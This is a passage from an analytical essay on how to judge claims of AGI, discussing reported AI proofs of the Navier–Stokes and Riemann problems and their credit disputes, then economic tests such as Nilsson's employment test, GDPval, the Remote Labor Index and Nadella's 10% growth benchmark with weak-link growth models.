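OpenAI had announced a solution to another of Clay's problems on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth. The alternative is a blowup, in which the speed given by the equations becomes infinite within a finite time. OpenAI's proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and blows up while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Clay's statement of the problem allows such a force, but the result leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without one.

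OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company's staff directed the work. On 1 September they heard a rumour that someone had resolved two of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems, so they started an internal model on all the open ones. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. About 100 agents soon solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction). The staff then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Later they used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

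The successful group had roughly 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them had run throughout, they would have used about a century of machine time. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

OpenAI's staff therefore chose the problem and decided where to focus the effort, but most of the mathematical ideas they passed on came from the agents. The rumour also helped, even though it turned out to be about different equations, because hearing that a problem has been solved gives people good reason to spend money on it.

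Credit for the approach is disputed. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the use of an outside force to produce a blowup. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been extending that work, and released AI-assisted results on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying the pair's approach after word of it spread. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before they released it. In its announcement, OpenAI conceded that data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. It has also said an internal investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts.

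Even if the agents copied nothing, they could read and build on a stored copy of the internet, which may have included the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the solution as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models.

Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. In early December, mathematicians still had less confidence in this proof than in Alpöge's. Alpöge and Buckmaster have since claimed a blowup with no outside force, in a 79-page paper published on the same day as the Riemann proof. They did not release a data file needed to check a key step, so nobody outside the team could fully verify the result.

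### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model that produced its Navier–Stokes proof. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results.

The size of the release is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody could read so many papers in a few weeks. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* describes mathematicians as "scrambling to assess their correctness and significance". Lean can help check correctness but not importance, and an AI could generate endless correct variations on a theorem that add almost nothing. Judging the release also requires knowing how many problems the model tried.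 In its September effort, OpenAI attempted all the open Clay problems and announced a solution to only one.

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this doubt because people had named it in advance, so nobody could say that Anthropic had picked an obscure problem that happened to suit a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, calls the hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most clearly named as a warning sign.

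### An enzyme and a theory of gravity

Science outside mathematics has no equivalent of Lean. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic was claiming a biological discovery (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). *The New York Times* then asked how much of the discovery was Claude's (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

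If the group is right, Claude did not find the enzyme system by itself, and the group had already decided that the system was worth studying. Claude may still have contributed something valuable, such as an explanation the group had missed. To establish who had the idea, one would need the group's conversations with Claude and a record of what the group knew beforehand, since a laboratory experiment can show only whether an enzyme works as claimed.

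The Stanford physicist's quantum gravity paper, which credits GPT-6 Astra, has a more basic problem, because physicists dispute the result itself. Oppenheim objects that the theory may not agree with general relativity where it should, and even a flawless Lean version would not settle that. Lean could confirm that the paper's equations follow from its assumptions, but not that they describe gravity.

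| Case | Who chose the problem | Who chose the approach | Who did the work | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann in 1859; Alpöge took it up | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Mostly Claude near the end, by Alpöge's account | Several Lean checkers, run by independent mathematicians; no full human reading yet |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Mathematicians; OpenAI's staff took it up | Agents, with steering from staff; Buckmaster alleges copying | About 10,000 agents | Lean; Clay's review continues |
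| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Mathematicians, for the long-standing problems | Division between staff and model unclear | An unreleased OpenAI model | Lean for many; mathematicians are still assessing the rest |
| Enzyme system | The Copenhagen group, by its account | Disputed | Disputed between the group and Claude | Laboratory evidence can test the enzyme but not the division of credit |
| Quantum gravity paper | Physicists, decades ago | Division between the physicist and Astra unclear | The physicist, with help from Astra | Other physicists, some of whom reject it; no experiment |

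### Evidence of Nobel-level ability

The Riemann proof is very strong evidence of Nobel-level performance in mathematics. Proving unsolved theorems is one of Amodei's examples, and this was the most famous unsolved theorem, so it would be unreasonable to require a harder one.

Amodei also expects powerful AI to work alone for long periods and ask for clarification when necessary. Alpöge did much more than clarify, since he chose the approach that made the proof possible. OpenAI's agents had less mathematical guidance and so came closer to this independence, but their proof is less well established. A system that found a proof as well established as Alpöge's, with as little guidance as OpenAI describes, would meet the mathematical part of Amodei's definition more convincingly than either result does.

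Marcus and Brundage's bet also limits computing costs to around $1 million per task. The Navier–Stokes effort reportedly cost $15 million, according to ENTER.CO, so it would be far over the budget even if the judges accepted it as a Nobel-calibre discovery.

None of this shows that the systems perform at the same level in most other fields, as Amodei's definition requires. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step, so a system can make thousands of mistakes and keep only what works. A biologist may need months to discover a mistake, and a novelist may never know for certain whether something was a mistake.

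### Whether a new method is a conceptual advance

The proofs are much weaker evidence of Einstein-like ability. Hassabis wants a system to choose the problem and has said that solving a conjecture is not enough. Riemann stated his hypothesis 167 years before Claude proved it, and its importance was already recognized with a million-dollar prize.

Some problems are famous because existing ideas can't solve them. In March 2026, Tao told an interviewer that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new method can also matter far beyond the problem that prompted it. Einstein, for example, relied on the geometry of curved spaces that Riemann had developed for mathematical reasons. The chain of theta lifts could be the first AI discovery in category C, where Shalyt and colleagues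 put new mathematical frameworks alongside general relativity.

A long proof also requires choosing which intermediate results to prove, and nobody had posed most of the ones in those 17 million lines. This is a form of problem choice, but it is easier than Einstein's, because an intermediate result is useful if it helps complete the proof. Einstein had no such agreed goal when he began to question Newton's theory of gravity.

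Whether the method is a conceptual advance depends on what mathematicians can do with it. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that Tao, after seeing the proof, said "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it and compared the approach to strip-mining. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that in September he and 24 other Fields medallists had written that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. If nobody understands a machine's solution, solving the problem is no longer a good proxy for understanding.

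Tao's judgement may be premature, because people had had little time to study the proof. Hector Pasten, a Chilean mathematician, expects a correct and well-understood proof to be "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics. The best evidence would be other people using the chain of theta lifts to solve problems it was not designed for. If they do, the reply holds for the method, though some of the credit for the idea would belong to Alpöge and to Stepanov. If they find only an enormous combination of known techniques, the proof will be a feat of problem-solving, though Claude will still have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

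Neither outcome would have much direct economic effect. The hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, and mathematicians had for decades derived results by assuming it was true. Any large effect would have to come from applying the same abilities elsewhere. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself, but a proof about prime numbers cannot show whether he is right.

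## Economic criteria based on paid work

Several criteria for AGI are based on whether a system can do the work that employers and customers pay people to do. They test this ability directly, whereas a proof about prime numbers is little evidence that a machine could run a hotel or prepare a company's accounts. Unlike Nadella's growth target, they concern capability, so a system could meet them before it had changed the economy. The best known are Nils Nilsson's employment test, the definition in OpenAI's charter, and Mustafa Suleyman's challenge to turn $100,000 into $1 million.

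### Three tests and their hidden settings

Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested in 2005 replacing the Turing test with the employment test. "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by ...", he wrote, in a passage that Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces. He expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and he answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He would measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of 22 job titles includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. At least eight of the 22 are mainly manual, so a system without a body could do 14 at most.

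Nilsson also made the test easier to apply. According to *What is AGI?* (2013) from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, he required only that a machine be able to do a job, whether or not anyone has automated it. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip manufacturing did.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sets a higher standard of quality than Nilsson's definition, because a machine has to do the work better than people and not just acceptably, but it covers only "most" of the work. Sarma and colleagues at RAND use a similar definition but require only work "at or above human level", so a machine that exactly matched people would be AGI under their definition but not under OpenAI's.

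OpenAI has worded its definition of AGI in different ways. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. A system that reasoned brilliantly but could not use ordinary office software might meet this definition and still do very little paid work. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not repeat the economic definition.

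Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now heads Microsoft's AI division, proposed his "modern Turing test" in a 2023 book. As Fortune (2023) describes it, the AI has to think of an original product, plan an online business, find manufacturers and put the product on sale. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, quotes his shorter version from January 2026, which adds that the AI must make the $1 million legally. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*, Suleyman wants to measure "artificial capable intelligence", which he regards as a milestone on the way to AGI rather than AGI itself.

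Hackaday's *The Turing Test is Dead* (2023) objects that most people would fail this test, while a simple spreadsheet script that picked mutual funds might pass given enough time. At a return of 7% a year, $100,000 grows to $1 million in 34 years. Suleyman's 2023 version excludes the script because it requires a product and allows the AI only a few months, but the shorter version sets no deadline. An agent could also pass by luck. If it staked all its money on a fair bet paying ten times the stake, it would pass one time in ten, so examiners would need to run the test many times and average the returns. Even then, a thousand equally able agents selling similar products would take customers from one another, and most would fail.

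| Setting | Nilsson's employment test | OpenAI's charter | Suleyman's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which work | Jobs that people ordinarily do, with a sample list | "Economically valuable work", with no list | Starting one online business |
| What share | No exact pass mark | "Most" | One success |
| Physical work | Included | Not mentioned | Left to manufacturers |
| Quality | Acceptable | Better than humans, but unclear which humans | A tenfold return |
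| Supervision | Not mentioned | "Highly autonomous" | Unclear how much human help is allowed |
| Cost | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | $100,000 of capital; unclear whether this covers computing |

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, calls such unstated choices "hidden parameters" and argues that they largely determine the verdict. Cost is an easy one to overlook. AI Impacts' *Human-level AI* (2014) distinguishes human-level AI "at any cost" from human-level AI "at human cost". A machine that translates contracts well for $3,000 an hour can do the work, but a law firm would not replace a $60-an-hour translator with it.

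### The case for using paid work

Paid work is extremely varied. The jobs on Nilsson's short list alone require language, arithmetic, physical skill, patience with customers and some understanding of marital problems. Work is also unpredictable, since a hotel manager cannot know in advance which guest will lose a passport. A developer can train a model on thousands of past exam questions, but it is much harder to prepare one for everything that happens in a hotel.

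The people who judge paid work have no reason to care about AGI. A shopkeeper who hires a bookkeeper wants correct accounts and will complain or stop paying if they are wrong. The shopkeeper's opinion is therefore more independent than that of an AI company's president at a product launch. The price also roughly indicates how much the work matters to somebody, whereas a benchmark designer has to guess which puzzles are important. Anyone who thinks AGI should be able to do what people do has good reason to consider paid work, since people do it for most of the working week.

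Researchers lose some of this independence when they turn work into a test. Somebody has to select the jobs, write the instructions and decide what counts as good enough, and that person may have an interest in the result.

### Tasks, jobs and wages

Whether a machine meets an economic criterion can depend on the unit counted, even if everyone agrees about what the machine can do. Suppose a town has 100 workers in four occupations, each consisting of ten tasks.

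| Occupation | Workers | Yearly wage | Tasks the machine does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 20 | $150,000 | 10 of 10 |
| Accountant | 20 | $90,000 | 10 of 10 |
| Nurse | 25 | $80,000 | 6 of 10 |
| Cleaner | 35 | $30,000 | 1 of 10 |

The machine outperforms people at most of the tasks (27 of 40, or 68%), but it can do only half of the jobs (two of four) completely. Those two jobs employ only 40% of the workers but earn 61% of the wages. If the town counted only desk work, the machine would score 100%.

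The result is also fragile. If the machine fails at just one of the accountants' tasks, such as persuading a client to hand over missing receipts, its share of tasks falls only to 65%. But it can no longer do the whole job of an accountant, so its share of wages falls from 61% to 38%.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI" has arrived once agents can pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by money. The machine in the example would meet this threshold as long as it could get those receipts.

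Weighting by money is sensible for estimating how much of the economy AI could affect, but less so for judging intelligence, because wages also depend on how many people can do a job, how well they can bargain and what licences the law requires. In the example, an engineer counts five times as much as a cleaner, even though cleaning an unfamiliar house has proved very hard for robots.

### Comparing machines with professionals

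*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's main attempt to measure professional work. OpenAI chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, then selected the highest-earning mainly digital occupations in each. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

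Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The researchers used 220 of these for the main comparison. Other experts in the same occupation read the instructions and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

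In October 2025, the experts rated work by Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time, and preferred GPT-5's work to the human's 39.0% of the time. Both models are now more than a year old. OpenAI designed the test, but a competitor's model scored highest, which is some evidence that the company did not bias it toward its own models. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

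A score near 50% seems close to the charter's threshold, but the charter also requires autonomy. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time GPT-5 would save an expert who checks its work and redoes the task if the work isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R is the time needed to review its work, w is its chance of winning the comparison, and H is the time an expert needs to do the task alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The model alone is 90 times as fast as the expert, but only 1.12 times as fast when the expert reviews its work and redoes it if it falls short. Using GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of comparisons, would have taken the expert longer than working alone.

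This calculation slightly disadvantages the models by leaving out the time a manager would spend checking a person's work, but it also favors them by ignoring the cost of serious mistakes. When other experts examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but worse than the human's. They judged about 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

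### Completing freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete whole projects that freelancers had already done. The 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, include video animation, architecture, product design, computer games and data analysis. The agent receives the client's instructions and files. Three people then compare its result with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work ordered. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

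The average project took a freelancer 28.9 hours, though half took 11.5 hours or less. The best agent at the launch in October 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic. About 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. Agents delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and drew a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next.

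In these results, the ranking of systems can depend on whether one counts projects or their dollar value. Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 1.7%, but the projects GPT-5 completed were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's were worth $858. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, which made up only 1.2% of the total value of $143,991.

By mid-2026 the scores were much higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Some of the improvement may come from better software that the testers put around the models. Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six, so it was far from outperforming people at most of this work. Companies have since released stronger models.

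### Why the measurements disagree

GPT-5 won 39.0% of the comparisons in GDPval and completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both figures can be right, but a difference in pass marks probably doesn't explain the gap. Work slightly worse than a professional's loses in GDPval, whereas it could pass in the Remote Labor Index if a reasonable client would accept it.

The kind of work explains more of the difference in results. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval concentrates on activities that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Their freelancers did much more design, audio and video work. Models are weaker at this work, partly because they often fail to detect visual errors in three-dimensional drawings or games, and so don't correct them.

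Projects in the Remote Labor Index also take about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks, and a client may reject a whole project because one part is missing. If a project consisted of four pieces of work and a model had an independent 40% chance of getting each one right, it would complete the project only 2.6% of the time. Real chances are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model can do fairly well on single tasks and still complete almost no projects. Within GDPval, too, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours.

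GDPval's instructions also contain everything the worker needs. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing some context, such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. Employees constantly have to work this out, since a manager may ask for "something on the Spanish figures by Thursday" and expect them to know the rest.

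Other tests put current models between these extremes. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), agents use realistic files and software to do long tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. The best model in January 2026 succeeded at 24.0% of them. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional tasks from 55 areas of industry and includes newer models. Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% and GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the claims of September 2026, passes 42.6%. Neither passes most of the tasks, even though the test only uses tasks with outcomes that examiners can verify, which should suit AI.

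These percentages don't measure the share of the economy that AI can do. GDPval leaves out manual work and communication with other people, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out teamwork and projects that require talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these benchmarks to go together with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole digital professions. This seems right, because a profession consists largely of deciding what needs doing and dealing with the people who want it done.

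Aguilera Briones argues that economic definitions cannot settle a claim about AGI without evidence that machines are actually replacing labour. Such evidence would be valuable, but its absence would prove little. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still employ the secretary so that she can spend her own time on law. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Foresight Institute points out that it could apply to machines that are better than people at everything. People might keep their jobs because the machines were being used for more valuable work.

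### A bundle of narrow systems

If a company built 1,000 narrow programs, each better than people at a different occupation, together they would outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They might then meet the charter's definition, which refers to "systems" in the plural, although none of them could do another's job.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes the summary of Nilsson's 2005 article, which argues that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most paid tasks. This makes the ability a necessary condition for human-level AI. Nilsson also rejects special-purpose programs as a way of getting there and calls for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of thousands of jobs. Treating his employment test as sufficient therefore leaves out the part of his proposal about generality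 and learning.

People are specialists too, and MIRI doubts that any single human could pass the professional exams for a long list of jobs. In that sense, an economy of people is also a bundle of specialists. But a bookkeeper who loses her job can train as a nurse, which a bookkeeping program cannot do. Adams and colleagues describe the same limit in Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Engineers would have had to reprogram Watson before it could work in insurance, which Adams and colleagues compare to performing brain surgery on a person for every new kind of task.

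Narrow programs probably could not do most jobs, because most jobs include surprises. A hotel manager, for example, has to deal with burst pipes and sick or rude guests. A program that handled all of these as well as a good manager would no longer be very narrow. But people have made this argument too confidently before. MIRI observes that a researcher in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as proof of AGI, whereas Google built one partly by mapping almost every road in advance. Engineers may find similar shortcuts for other jobs.

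### Jobs that do not exist yet

A single system might also be able to do every existing job but not learn a new one. The charter does not specify whether "most economically valuable work" means the work of 2018, the work of today or whatever people will need next. If new kinds of work replaced 3% of work each year, this system could do less than half of all work after 23 years, and it would no longer qualify as AGI even though its abilities had not changed.

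Mazeika and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI could do all current remote work but not learn new jobs. Electronic calculators took over the work of clerks who did sums by hand, but could not do the jobs those clerks moved to. An AI that could do all current remote work, without being narrowly fitted to its training tasks, would probably have many of the general skills that people use to learn. This inference is reasonable, and researchers could test it by keeping several occupations out of the training data, giving the system the manuals and practice that a human trainee gets, and measuring how long it takes to do each job properly. If developers have to train a new version for each occupation, the system's ability to learn new jobs depends partly on them.

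### Abilities that nobody pays for

A test based on paid work measures only indirectly some of the abilities that people mostly use without pay, such as bringing up children, comforting friends and settling quarrels between neighbours. It covers these because nurseries, counsellors and mediators charge for similar services, but it misses abilities that have no commercial equivalent. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 while working as a patent examiner at the Swiss patent office. A machine that examined patents better than he did could pass the test for his occupation without producing any ideas about space and time.

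A machine can also have an ability and still fail an economic criterion, because customers sometimes pay for a person rather than an ability. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, but audiences still pay to watch grandmasters. The machine outperforms the grandmaster if the job is to win games, but if the job is to be someone chess fans want to watch, it may never qualify, however intelligent it becomes.

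## Economic growth as the measure

Satya Nadella would judge AI by how fast economies grow, which depends on both what AI can do and how widely companies use it. Economists usually measure output by gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, and normally adjust for inflation when calculating growth.

### Two versions of the 10% benchmark

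Nadella proposed the measure in February 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript, Patel's *Satya Nadella*, he says that if AI is like the Industrial Revolution, "let's have that Industrial Revolution type of growth". He mentions 10%, 7% and 5%, the last for the developed world after inflation, before settling on "the world growing at 10%". He was then offering growth as a better benchmark than AGI, but a month later he used it to define AGI. In Madrona's *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision* (2025), his test for "when can we say AGI has arrived" is whether the developed world is growing at 10%.

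The two versions can lead to different conclusions. Developed countries produce roughly 60% of world output at market exchange rates. If they grew at 10% and everyone else at 4%, the world would grow at 7.6%. That would meet the March version but not the February one. Nadella also doesn't say how many years the growth must last.

Some of Nadella's economics is wrong. He told Patel that the developed world grows at about 2%, or zero after inflation, but the usual figure already excludes inflation. GeekWire's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has a formula to gauge the long-term success* (2025) compares his 10% threshold with US growth of 2.8% in 2024, which is an inflation-adjusted figure. He also suggested that growth may have peaked at 10% during the Industrial Revolution. Economic historians put British growth between 1780 and 1830 at roughly 1% to 2% a year, so his threshold is several times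 higher. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth and in a little over seven years at 10%.

### Nadella's case against self-certification

Nadella chose growth because he doesn't trust AI companies to announce AGI themselves. He told Patel that "us self-claiming some AGI milestone" was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and in March he added that models had already reached the top of the existing tests. A laboratory can pick a benchmark, train a model for it and publish the score, whereas GDP is calculated from millions of transactions by government statisticians who have no stake in whether AGI has arrived. This independence is the best feature of his proposal, and neither Amodei's criterion nor Hassabis's has an equivalent.

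He also argues that a company that spends $100 billion on equipment needs to earn roughly $100 billion a year from it. Customers will pay that much only if they gain several times as much, and he thinks gains on that scale require growth across the whole economy. He expects such growth to give companies the "social permission" to keep spending.

The argument is a sound test of whether the investment is worthwhile, but it doesn't imply 10% growth. If customers gained $500 billion a year from that $100 billion of equipment, the gain would be 0.5% of the world economy, which Patel puts at about $100 trillion. Microsoft could make an excellent return while growth stayed close to normal.

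Nadella had a reason to prefer a demanding threshold, because an early declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft money under its contract with OpenAI at the time. But Microsoft would not control how economic growth is measured.

### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published a calculation that became the standard reference for people who expect little growth from AI. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would change within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated that AI could help with about 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable for about 23% of those, so AI would change 4.6% of all tasks. Early studies suggested savings of about 27% in labour costs, and labour accounts for a little over half of all costs, so the average saving on those tasks would be 14.4%.

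4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

This figure is the increase in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) over the whole decade. GDP would rise somewhat more because firms would also invest. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate of the GDP increase as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. Meeting Nadella's threshold would take about eight extra percentage points of growth every year.

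Both of Acemoglu's inputs are now dated. The savings came from experiments with early language-model tools, before agents could work for hours, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision rather than language models. But the formula predicts modest growth even with much larger inputs. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, productivity would rise by 25% over the decade, or about 2.3% a year. The formula approximates the effects of small changes, so it becomes less reliable as the changes get larger.

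*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more serious objection that Acemoglu leaves out AI's effect on research. If AI helps scientists and engineers find better methods, the savings can keep growing past 14.4%. Even without that effect, economists who accepted his framework got different results. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some inputs and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two quantities but counts a wider range of occupations.

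### Weak links

Many growth economists think a very capable machine could have a small effect because most production needs many different tasks. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. The computer calculates almost instantly, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. Economists call the slow tasks weak links because they limit output as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain.

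A small model shows how much this matters. Imagine an economy with a continuous range of equally important tasks, numbered from 0 to 1, where yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. Output Y is the harmonic mean of these amounts:

Y = 1 / ∫₀¹ (1/yᵢ) di

The harmonic mean works like average speed. A driver who covers half the distance of a journey at 30 km/h cannot average more than 60 km/h, even if the other half takes no time.

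At first the workers are spread evenly, every yᵢ is 1, and output is 1. Then machines make a share s of the tasks free and unlimited. For those tasks 1/yᵢ falls to zero, so the integral falls to 1 − s. If the workers who used to do them stay put and have nothing useful to do, output becomes

Y = 1/(1 − s)

If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour, and output becomes

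Y = 1/(1 − s)²

In this model, making half of all tasks free would double output if the workers who had done them found no other work, and quadruple it if they all moved to the remaining tasks. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%, or 4% if every programmer found other work. The gain would be larger if the software also did other tasks.

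To meet Nadella's threshold for a decade, growth would have to rise from 2% to 10% a year. Ten years at 10% multiply output by 2.594, and ten years at 2% multiply it by 1.219. AI has to supply the ratio between them, which is 2.128. Solving for s gives

1 − 1/2.128 ≈ 53% if workers stay put

1 − 1/√2.128 ≈ 31% if workers move

Some of the model's assumptions raise AI's estimated effect on growth. AI does its share of the tasks perfectly and needs no electricity, equipment or supervision, and workers who move to new tasks are immediately as good at them as anyone else. Other assumptions lower the estimate. AI doesn't help with the tasks people still do, speed up research or create new kinds of work. The model also assumes that the ordinary 2% growth continues and that statisticians record all the extra output.

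The extra growth also ends when automation stops. If machines took over 53% of tasks in ten years and then no more, growth would return to 2% in the eleventh year, even though the machines were as capable as before. Read literally, Nadella's criterion would imply that AGI had been achieved and then lost.

### What growth models predict

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a more elaborate version of this model, in which firms choose when to replace workers with machines. Machines also help produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Improving the machines for tasks already automated would have achieved little, because the other tasks would have limited the gains.

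The forecasts in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) depend on how fast automation proceeds. If it continues as it has in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until, in the model, incomes become infinite around 2060. That can't literally happen, but it means that nothing in the model limits growth once machines do everything. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blog post's author expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

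| Forecast | Main assumption | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI changes 4.6% of tasks in ten years | 0.1 to 0.2 points a year added to GDP growth |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Automation continues as in past decades | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest scenario | The whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry | 13% a year by 2040 |
| Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh | Machines take over all work within 20 years | Rises from 2% to 18% a year |
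| Leopold Aschenbrenner | AI rapidly automates AI research | 30% a year or more by about 2030 |

The last two forecasts come from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which compares several scenarios. Under these forecasts, the economy might reach Nadella's threshold before 2030, shortly before 2040 or after 2075. The forecasts differ mainly in how many tasks people will keep doing and for how long. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model, in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

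None of these forecasts deserves much confidence. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they estimated which tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they describe as "heroic". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes figures from an earlier draft, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. Because the results moved by decades between drafts, the model is useful for understanding why bottlenecks matter but not for predicting when an explosion would happen.

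Checking AI's work may be one of the last bottlenecks to growth to disappear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification, not the cost of automation, limits growth, because someone has to confirm that the machine's work is correct. This fits the GDPval results, in which checking and redoing GPT-5's work used up nearly all the time it saved.

### Much more code, a few more releases

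Software is a good place to look for weak links because programmers adopted AI early and record every stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, which reduced the risk that the comparison group was also using AI undetected.

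| Stage of work | Output with all the AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
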